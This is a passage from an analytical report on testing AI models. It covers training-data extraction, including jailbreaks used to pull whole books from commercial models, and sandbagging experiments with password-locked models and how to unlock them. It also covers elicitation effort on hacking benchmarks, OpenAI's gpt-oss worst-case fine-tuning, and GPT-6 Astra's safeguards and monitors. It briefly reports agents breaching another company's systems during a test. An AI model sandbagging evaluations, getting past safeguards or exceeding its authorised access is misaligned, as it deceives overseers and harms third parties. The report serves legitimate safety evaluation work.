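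Researchers tested extraction on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 1,000 passages that appeared only once in its training data. The model generated 20 continuations from the first 50 tokens of each passage. Choosing the continuation with the highest probability under the model gave the exact original 50.8% of the time. Choosing by the best membership score, which estimates whether a text was in the training data, raised this to 51.0%, and several other scores lowered it.

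The scores were more useful for checking an answer. About half of the chosen continuations were wrong, and an attacker would not know which. The model's own probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.826, while the best membership score reached 0.879. With cut-offs that accepted 5% of the wrong answers, the membership score accepted 40.9% of the correct ones and the model's probability accepted 37.2%. Membership inference adds a little to extraction, but most of the signal is already in the model's own probabilities.

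The 51% does not mean that GPT-Neo memorised half of its training data. The creators of the benchmark chose passages that were fairly easy to extract. Differences of this kind explain much of the variation in published rates:

| Test | Passages | Opening | Continuation | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Uniform sample of the training data | 50 tokens | 50 tokens | Below 0.1% |
| Chen and Shokri, Pythia 6.9B | 1,000 from each of seven sources | Over 100 tokens | 10 tokens | 10.5% |
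| Al Sahili and colleagues, GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1,000 that were fairly easy to extract | 50 tokens | 50 tokens | About 51% |

The models and their training data differ too, so these figures alone can't establish which model leaks more. Within one test, using the same 1,000 passages, the rate rose with model size, from 19.8% for a model with 125 million parameters to 70.6% for one with 6 billion.

Al Sahili and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on private records. They fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron, including 2,000 with a phone number that they would later try to recover. The table shows how often each model produced the correct number from the text before it, depending on how many times the email appeared in the fine-tuning data:

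| Model | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models' earlier training data may have included some of these numbers. But leakage rose steeply with repetition, which suggests that fine-tuning caused much of it. Developers should therefore test fine-tuned models directly for extraction, especially of short secrets such as phone numbers, even if membership attacks do as badly as they did on Nemecek and colleagues' clinical model.

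### A low average and a whole book

A memorisation rate is an average over an enormous amount of text, so even a low rate can mean many memorised passages. A trillion tokens of training data contain 10 billion passages of 100 tokens, and a model that memorised 0.01% of them could reproduce a million.

Testers also can't tell from the average how the memorised passages are distributed. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains 1,000 such passages. If a model had memorised that novel completely and nothing else in its trillion tokens of training data, its rate would be 0.00001%, and a random sample of a million passages would have about a 90% chance of missing the novel entirely. Such a sample could also miss a page of personal details that many websites have copied. Testers have to look for these cases deliberately, for example by choosing texts that appear often in the training data or would do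 the most harm if they leaked.

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could extract whole books from four commercial models through their public services. They mainly used books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, had largely memorised. They gave each model a short opening from the book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. Their score is the share of the book that the model reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word blocks, so short chance matches do not count.

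Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the books when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to jailbreak them. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

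These results come from single runs with different settings for each model, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using them to rank the models' overall risk. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet they recovered almost all of two copyrighted books and two older ones. An average over all the books a model trained on would probably have hidden these cases.

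The researchers told the four companies about the method on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app. When the waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

### Memorisation behind a refusal

The model that produced 95.8% of the book had already memorised that text when it first refused. GPT-4.1 scored 4.0% because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score does not measure how much more of the book it had memorised.

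Developers often train models to make extraction harder, as *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) notes. This training teaches the model to respond differently to certain requests but does not necessarily erase the memorized text. Most of the effect that Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2 remained after the model was trained as an assistant.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text it memorised in earlier training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on one author's books reproduced more text from books by other authors. Those other books were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models must have learned the text earlier. NIST describes a similar attack that used fine-tuning to recover personal information from the original training data. It also warns that attackers have recovered data that developers had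 supposedly made a model "unlearn".

Whether text is stored in the model or appears only in its answers may matter for copyright. Ahmed and colleagues report that judges in two US cases noted that the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. A German court, in a ruling then under appeal, found that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. If that view prevails, training a model to refuse to reproduce the text would not remove the developer's liability for what the model has memorised.

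A developer needs to test for extraction before refusal training, much as it tests dangerous abilities with a helpful-only model, and again in the finished product. Google tested the pretrained-only version of the original Gemma for extraction. Ahmed and colleagues tested finished products by attacking commercial services with their safeguards on. If a company publishes the weights, the test before refusal training matters more, because anyone can fine-tune the refusals away.

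## How testing effort changes a capability score

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can mislead in the same way as GPT-4.1's low score on *Harry Potter*. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have done enough to bring it out.

### Forms of effort

Testers can try harder in five main ways, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of effort | What the tester does | Who else can do it |
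|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewords the task, adds worked examples or tells the model to keep trying | Any user |
| Tools | Gives the model a command line, a web browser or software that helps it manage long tasks | Any user with some technical skill |
| More attempts or time | Repeats the task, or allows more hours, steps or tokens | Any user who can pay |
| Helpful-only version | Uses a version without refusal training | Anyone who can retrain the model; a jailbreak has part of the same effect |
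| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on examples of the task | A thief with the weights, some paying customers, and everybody if the weights are public |

The order is only approximate, because each form removes a different obstacle. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper behind one of the exploit-writing benchmarks that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1, tested models on 898 known software vulnerabilities, using programmes that switch off the companies' filters for approved security researchers. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks, because its refusal training is part of the model itself. Better tools would not have helped with those tasks, but a helpful-only version probably would have.

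### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a company sets a threshold of 20% on a set of hacking tasks, and its model solves each task in 5% of attempts. If the testers allow k independent attempts and count a task as solved when any of them works, the model's expected score is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. That is 5% with one attempt, 19% with four, 23% with five and 40% with ten, so allowing a fifth attempt puts the same model over the threshold.

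Attempts are independent if a failure on a task tells the tester nothing about the next try. As with the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, that is unlikely when some tasks are much harder than others. All the models in this table solve 5% of tasks on the first attempt:

| How the successes are spread | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance on every task | 5% | 23% | 40% |
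| 20% chance on a quarter of the tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| 50% chance on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Certain success on a twentieth of the tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Uneven difficulty always makes the score lower than the formula predicts, and the last two models would never reach the threshold. In *ExploitBench*, for example, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave each model three runs at 41 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, produced a full exploit for 18 bugs in at least one run, with a median of two successes in three runs on those bugs. If it had succeeded exactly twice on each, its success rate per run across all 41 bugs would have been 29%. Three independent runs at that rate on every bug would have solved about 26 bugs, but the model mostly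 solved the same ones again.

Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts if each one builds on the last. ExploitBench lets a model submit work any number of times during a run and shows it which steps of the attack succeeded. A human attacker who reads the failed attempts and adjusts the prompt has a similar advantage.

Extra attempts are useful only to an attacker who can recognise the successful one. A hacker can run ten exploits against the target and keep the one that works. Someone with ten plans for a biological weapon, only one of them sound, may have no safe or cheap way to find out which. Picking one at random gives no better chance of success than a single attempt. A limit on attempts that is too strict for a hacking test might therefore be reasonable for a biology test.

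Testers also repeat tasks to measure a model's success rate more accurately. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, recommends running each test several times because AI systems perform inconsistently. With only 20 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20% would score 5% or less about 7% of the time. Averaging more attempts reduces that error, whereas keeping only the best one raises the expected score. Readers can't interpret a result based on "ten attempts" unless the system card specifies whether the score is the average or the best.

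Irregular groups tasks by difficulty and defines a model's capability level as the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a preset value, such as 10%. That level depends on the number of attempts allowed per task. If one success in five independent attempts counts as solving a task, the model reaches the 10% mark on harder tasks, which it solves only about 2.1% of the time in a single attempt, so its measured capability level is higher.

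### Abilities hidden behind a password

To measure how much of a model's ability a method recovers, researchers need to know how much ability the model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid the ability themselves. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured the true score with the password, then tried to reach it without the password.

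Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good examples. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. On one task, explaining mistakes in computer code, fine-tuning on reference answers produced scores well below the true score, however many answers the researchers used.

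The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as demonstrations, the locked models outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below their true ability. The researchers point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, because the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

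Testers who lack good demonstrations but can tell right answers from wrong ones can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries the task and training reinforces its successes. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse on maths because the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved the problems, which left few successes to reinforce.

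Greenblatt and colleagues did not measure how much capability prompting could recover, because they had made no special effort to protect their models against it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did test prompting in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it conceals its ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless they received a password, and another team had to identify the sandbagging models.

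Prompts mostly misled the second team. They raised the score of Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, less than those of some honest models, and even apparently unrelated prompts raised honest models' scores. After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal activity, the team had classified only one of the five models correctly, and it recommended releasing only Cedar.

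During the game, the team caught Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, by fine-tuning it on one correct example, which recovered its full hidden ability. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking task where Oak, the other one, was sandbagging. It classified two of the five models correctly. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the same method recovered Oak's full ability too.

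The same training also raised some scores too far. Oak's score on the hacking task rose by about 35 percentage points, although giving it the password raised the score by only 13. One honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Most models approached a perfect score at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning game from the example. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the best test result, which favours high scores. Fine-tuning can therefore train a model to do well on the test as well as reveal what it could already do, so a higher score does not prove that the model was sandbagging.

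Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of the hidden performance in either sandbagger, and most scores fell. Taylor and colleagues note that this kind of training had worked in earlier studies, which often used examples much closer to the test. Their result still suggests that a helpful-only model may answer every dangerous question but answer some worse than it could.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted way to recover hidden ability. Editing a model's internal values may be an alternative. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King compared these values when a model performed honestly and when it held back, then set a few of them to the honest level. In 11 password-locked models, this recovered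 94–101% of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores, about as much as fine-tuning. Adding random noise, which some researchers had proposed as a low-effort test for sandbagging, failed on all 11.

The edit is useful to safety testers because Le and colleagues could derive it from school science questions and then use it to recover withheld answers about hazardous subjects. But in the main tests they obtained the honest values by entering the password, which a real tester would not have. They suggest that a few examples of honest work could be used instead. The method recovered only 44% of the gap in one model that another team had locked, and it failed on models with a defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts their internal processing again at every step.

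Researchers had trained all these models to underperform. A model that learned to do so on its own might be harder to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence of this in a toy experiment, where models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it afterwards, though the examples did eventually unlock them.

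### Effort in current models

Testers can't directly measure the full ability of a commercial model, so they can only check whether more effort raises its score. Anthropic did this by running ExploitBench on Mythos 5.1 in two ways. In the first, the model made one uninterrupted attempt of up to 300 turns. In the second, if the model stopped early without a full exploit, the test software told it to keep trying, a prompt that any user could have typed. This raised the average number of capability flags, which mark 16 possible steps towards a complete attack, from 11.80 to 12.61, or by about 7%.

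In the original study, Lee and Brumley gave the models more coaching. Their software also told a model to submit something after 50 turns without a submission, and to focus on its best remaining option once it had used three-quarters of its turns. The table shows how many of the 41 bugs each model could turn into a controlled way of manipulating the JavaScript engine, an intermediate step towards a full exploit.

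| Model | Plain | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 ranks below Gemini 3.1 Pro without coaching and far above it with coaching. Gemini declined partly because connection failures that ended its runs early became about three times as common. But coaching can also distract a model, and Mythos Preview produced 16 full exploits with coaching, down from 18 without it.

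Lee and Brumley use the plain results for their main ranking because the coached results reflect both hacking ability and a model's tendency to follow instructions. That makes sense for comparing models, but the better of the two results seems more relevant to a release decision, because an attacker can choose whichever approach works better with the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combined the results from both versions and found that Mythos Preview had produced full exploits for 21 of the 41 bugs, more than in either version alone.

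Tools had a similar effect on GPT-5.5. With Codex, OpenAI's coding program, the model reached the step in the table on 20 bugs instead of 13, and the average cost of a run fell from $51 to $10. It also completed one full exploit, compared with none without Codex. A tester who used only the plain software would have underestimated what the model could do and how cheaply an attacker could do it.

The effect of extra time depends on the model. In *ExploitGym*, each model had two hours per task, and Mythos Preview exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers extended the limit to six hours for these two models, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and gained almost nothing afterwards. Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks well after two hours, with no clear levelling off. The two-hour test therefore measured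 nearly everything Opus 4.6 could do with that setup but missed part of what Mythos Preview could do. If testers keep the same time limit as models improve, scores may increasingly understate what the best models can do.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with both time limits, and the model did better than Mythos 5. One weakness is that each model judged whether its own successful attacks had used the intended vulnerability.

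Extra testing time adds less when the task is easier. In another experiment, Anthropic asked models to reproduce 18 bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, without requiring a full attack. Mythos Preview reproduced 14 of them, 13 within the first 40 minutes and the last after about three hours.

Some models also make little use of the time they have. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks in *ExploitGym*, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. In the recorded runs, it often decided early that a bug was not exploitable and gave up. A prompt to continue might have raised its score, although the coaching in ExploitBench made little difference to the same model. Poor persistence and poor judgement about which bugs were worth pursuing may therefore both have lowered its score.

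An attacker can also use more than one model. At least one tested model solved each of 239 ExploitGym tasks, counting the six-hour runs. That is about 50% more tasks than Mythos Preview solved alone in two hours. Testing one model at a time before release will not measure what the new model adds to such a combination.

### Which failures count

Testers can't try every prompt, tool and training method, so they need a rule for when to stop. One published procedure starts with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and the best available software around the model. The testers then work through practice tasks and sort the remaining failures into three groups:

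- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a software fault that cuts off the instructions, or a model that gives up with most of its budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of its goal.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix for one task that would do harm on others. A model that checks every step may run out of time, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

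The testers must fix every spurious failure and make a serious attempt to fix the real ones. They can stop once they have dealt with all the main causes of failure, or with the five most important if new problems keep appearing. Then they run a separate set of test tasks. If a failure is spurious, they fix it and continue, or count the task as solved. Real failures count as failures if the testers tried to fix that type of problem during practice.

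For example, whenever Opus 4.7 gave up with most of its two hours left, the failure would probably count as spurious. The testers would then have to make the model continue or give it credit for the task. Giving credit could overstate its ability, since it might have failed anyway, but the procedure allows that error so that testers don't miss a danger.

The procedure also includes checks on the testers. A much better score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the testers tuned the model too closely to the practice set. They can also try their methods on a password-locked model to see whether they recover a known ability. In the final report, they must explain each remaining failure and state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team would try to beat their score.

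These rules were based on practical experience rather than on a full evaluation that used them or experiments showing that failures fall neatly into the three groups. Much also depends on who decides whether a failure is real, since a company that wants to release its model has a reason to say that it is. Requiring an explanation for every failure helps, because an outside reviewer can read the transcripts and disagree.

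### When a score is an upper limit

How informative a low capability score is depends on who did the testing, as with a red-team test that finds no dangerous misuse. The score is an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve only if the testers are at least as able as the attackers they represent. This is often realistic for a model that people can use only through the company's service, because a hundred full-time specialists have more labour and skill than lone attackers and can read the same published research.

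The same specialists can't match everyone who may work on a model with public weights over several years. Such an upper limit is therefore valid only for a particular period and form of access.

It also assumes that the model doesn't do better for the attacker than it did in the test. Fine-tuning can remove sandbagging, but only under three conditions, and the password experiments contain a failure of each:

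- The training must cover tasks on which the model holds back. Oak held back only on the hacking task, and training it on other tasks did not improve its score there.
- The training must reward the model's full ability. Demonstrations from a weaker model taught Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models to do less well than they could. This condition gets harder to meet as models overtake the people who write the demonstrations.
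- The training must find the better behaviour. Reinforcement learning had trouble with maths because the locked model so rarely produced a correct answer. A sandbagging model might even avoid its best strategies on purpose, so that training would never reinforce them.

A developer that can show its model is unlikely to sandbag may not need to fine-tune it, and good prompts with a helpful-only version may be enough. To check for sandbagging, the developer could look for scores below the trend of earlier models, or for unusually poor results on dangerous tasks compared with equally difficult harmless ones. But Cedar's trainers had taught it to imitate a real weaker model, and the team that examined it found nothing suspicious in its answers. Normal-looking results are therefore stronger evidence against sandbagging when nobody has deliberately trained the model to deceive testers.

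### When every model would fail

Testers can also try so hard that no model passes. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a task once in 1,000 tries will exceed the 20% threshold after 224 attempts. With enough expert examples, testers may train a weak model to do something it could not do before. A gate with no limit on effort would then block every release or trigger the strictest safeguards for every model, and the company would not learn which models are more dangerous.

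Greenblatt and colleagues use translation to illustrate the difference between revealing an ability and supplying it. Asking a model to act as a professional translator can reveal that it knows French, whereas including a French–English dictionary in the prompt gives it the knowledge. The distinction is less useful when an attacker could also supply the dictionary, because the attack does the same harm wherever the model's ability came from. The relevance of the test then depends on whether a realistic attacker has the examples, skill and access to do what the testers did.

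Testers can use a safety margin by making a moderate effort, estimating how much more effort would add to the score, and acting at a correspondingly lower score. In the earlier example, a company that wants the model to stay below 20% with ten independent attempts should act when the model's single-attempt success rate reaches about 2.2%. This threshold is cautious if some tasks are much harder than others, but it may be too lenient if an attacker can learn from each failure.

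The margin is hard to estimate. Coaching increased GPT-5.5's count in ExploitBench by 69% and Mythos Preview's by 6%, but halved Gemini's. A margin based on one model could therefore be far too small for the next. Testers can get a better estimate by trying several levels of effort on the new model, but it won't account for methods that nobody has invented yet.

Testers can also match their effort to a specific attacker. To simulate a novice using a public product, they might use ordinary tools, published jailbreaks and as many attempts as a modest budget allows. To simulate a state that might steal the weights, they would add fine-tuning by specialists. They would also fine-tune any model whose weights the company plans to publish, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The European Union's code of practice likewise asks developers to consider how well realistic misusers could elicit a model's abilities.

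Matching the testing effort to what a realistic attacker could manage makes a capability threshold easier to interpret, because the company can state the attacker's access, time and money along with the score. But this relies on the company's judgement of who will attack and how skilled they will be. A jailbreak or tool that takes an expert months to develop may later become available to novices for free, and the company would then have to test again with the novices' new resources. It works best to start with a realistic attacker and add a margin for the improvements that attacker is likely to get before the next test.

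Developers could make capability scores easier to judge by publishing them at several levels of effort. The curve for Opus 4.6 in ExploitGym was flat after half an hour, so testers would have learned little from giving it more time with the same prompts and tools. The curve for Mythos Preview was still rising, so its score was only a lower bound on what a patient attacker could get from it.

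## Two release decisions at OpenAI: gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, after judging that they were below the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra despite judging that the model was at Critical, the framework's highest level. The gpt-oss decision depended on elicitation, because OpenAI had to show that attackers could not get seriously dangerous help from the models even by retraining them. OpenAI had already accepted that Astra could do great damage, so its release depended on whether the safeguards would hold.

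### High and Critical

The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping novices make a known biological weapon. In biology, a model reaches Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering work without human help. In cybersecurity, either of two abilities is enough:

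- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- Given only a general goal, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end.

Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Most of these safeguards work only if the company controls access to the model.

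### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm

The larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Attackers can remove such a model's refusals, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that they can also train it to be better at causing harm.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at the company tried to make it as dangerous as they could. Other developers had estimated the risks of open-weight models by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that this tests the wrong version. The team trained one version to stop refusing, and two others to do as well as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI has not released any of these versions.

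The team simulated an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used the same training system that OpenAI used for its own reasoning models, so most real attackers at the time would probably have had worse tools.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. If the fine-tuned model was no more capable than o3, it was probably below High too. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to find out how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

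### Good answers, poor troubleshooting

In biology, the fine-tuned model answered written questions well but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed:

| Biology test | Human score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20%, experts | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40%, average | Above |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63%, 80th-percentile expert; 80%, expert consensus | Between the two |
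| ProtocolQA, errors in published laboratory protocols | 42%, median expert; 54%, higher expert baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4%, 80th-percentile expert | Below |

The released version scored about zero on the long-form questions, but only because it refused them.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of the four main biology tests, practical knowledge, by one point. In the model card, which covers a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 leads on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on these tests and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

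The fine-tuned model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models in biology, but its lead was clear only on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of dangerous capability without substantially advancing what open models can do. They did not fine-tune the other open models, so they probably underestimated what those models can do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not weaken their conclusion.

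The comparison also depended on timing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. The team warns that a series of open-weight models could reach High or Critical even if each was only slightly better than the last. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. On professional-level competition problems, with 12 attempts at each, the model scored 3 percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model had to combine several steps into a complete attack, every model scored zero without hints.

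Many of the failures came from managing time badly, making mistakes with tools or giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Some of these failures would count as spurious under the published procedure for sorting test failures. The team tried other ways to raise the score, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code in private, but would struggle to do so unnoticed on somebody else's live system.

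### The reviewers' objections

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They saw an early draft and results from a fine-tuned version of another model, o4-mini, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. It added training on finding errors in protocols, created TroubleshootingBench, and separated refusals from other failures in its results. It rejected three urgent recommendations:

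| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Generate several candidate answers and keep the best, on every test | It had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA, which represents real laboratory problems imperfectly | No other test provided the same information |
| Measure what an open model adds for someone who can also use closed models that sometimes refuse | Closed models rarely refused these mostly harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks |

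METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations and only part of the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA therefore seemed especially important to whether a model counted as High.

OpenAI replied that it makes these decisions through a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

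Astra's results give outsiders another reason to ask for these criteria. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests for High in biology. The exception was again ProtocolQA, on which it scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 54%. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, although it had judged o3 to be below High after a similar result. The company may have had good reasons for treating them differently, since the tests had changed and o3 also fell short on the newer TroubleshootingBench. But outsiders can't check those reasons without knowing the thresholds.

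The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

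### If the verdict on gpt-oss was wrong

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 and add a new classifier. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss, because people can run their own copies without OpenAI's filters, updates or account bans. OpenAI's result would therefore have to hold against future elicitation methods as well as those available in August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try a further round of general training to restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. A later attacker could try to improve on each of these.

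Filtering the training data is one protection that stays with the weights. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable model for which OpenAI had not reduced this data. Filtering at this strength therefore seems to have had little effect. One possible advantage, according to Wallace and colleagues, is that an attacker may not gain much by putting the missing data back.

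They expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new protections. Researchers have proposed stronger filtering and training methods that prevent harmful fine-tuning from working. The subject was still unsettled a year later, when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) appeared. That work and November's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) both cite OpenAI's fine-tuning study.

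Safeguards on released open-weight models remain easy to bypass, as FAR.AI showed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If tests show that a planned open-weight model is close to High, the developer's most dependable protection is to withhold the weights.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it considered all the models it had evaluated to be well below High in cybersecurity. It released its first High model in that category in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and released the model two days later.

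Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several hacking tests. Irregular ran the first two in this table, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, long attacks solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench, software resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
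| SRE-Bench, analysing programs without their source code, four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the older bugs were in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the bug it had been given and succeeded with a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark with 20 serious flaws in the same JavaScript engine, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unreported flaws.

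The tests closest to the definition of Critical targeted real, widely used products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the product's usual defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

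This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. The evidence is weaker that it can do so in "many" hardened critical systems, as the definition requires, because OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular's testers saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber tasks.

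OpenAI therefore had some room to call the model High and chose the stricter level. If that was a mistake, it mainly caused delay and extra restrictions, which are much easier to reverse than the release of gpt-oss's weights.

### Safeguards before and after the release

The Critical level required OpenAI to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful, unauthorised actions itself. The second risk was a practical concern after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it secured its systems. It held back some larger training runs, meant for future versions, for longer.

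Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted copies of Astra and tightened access to them. It also isolated risky work from the internet and required the model to pass behavioural tests before broader internal use. Automated monitors now read Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can alert staff who are able to stop the work.

For the public release, OpenAI used several layers of protection against misuse:

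- It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests even when they come with a jailbreak, and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky.
- A fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking or biology, and a slower one decides whether to block the answer.
- For higher-risk uses, another detector reads the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second system checks it.
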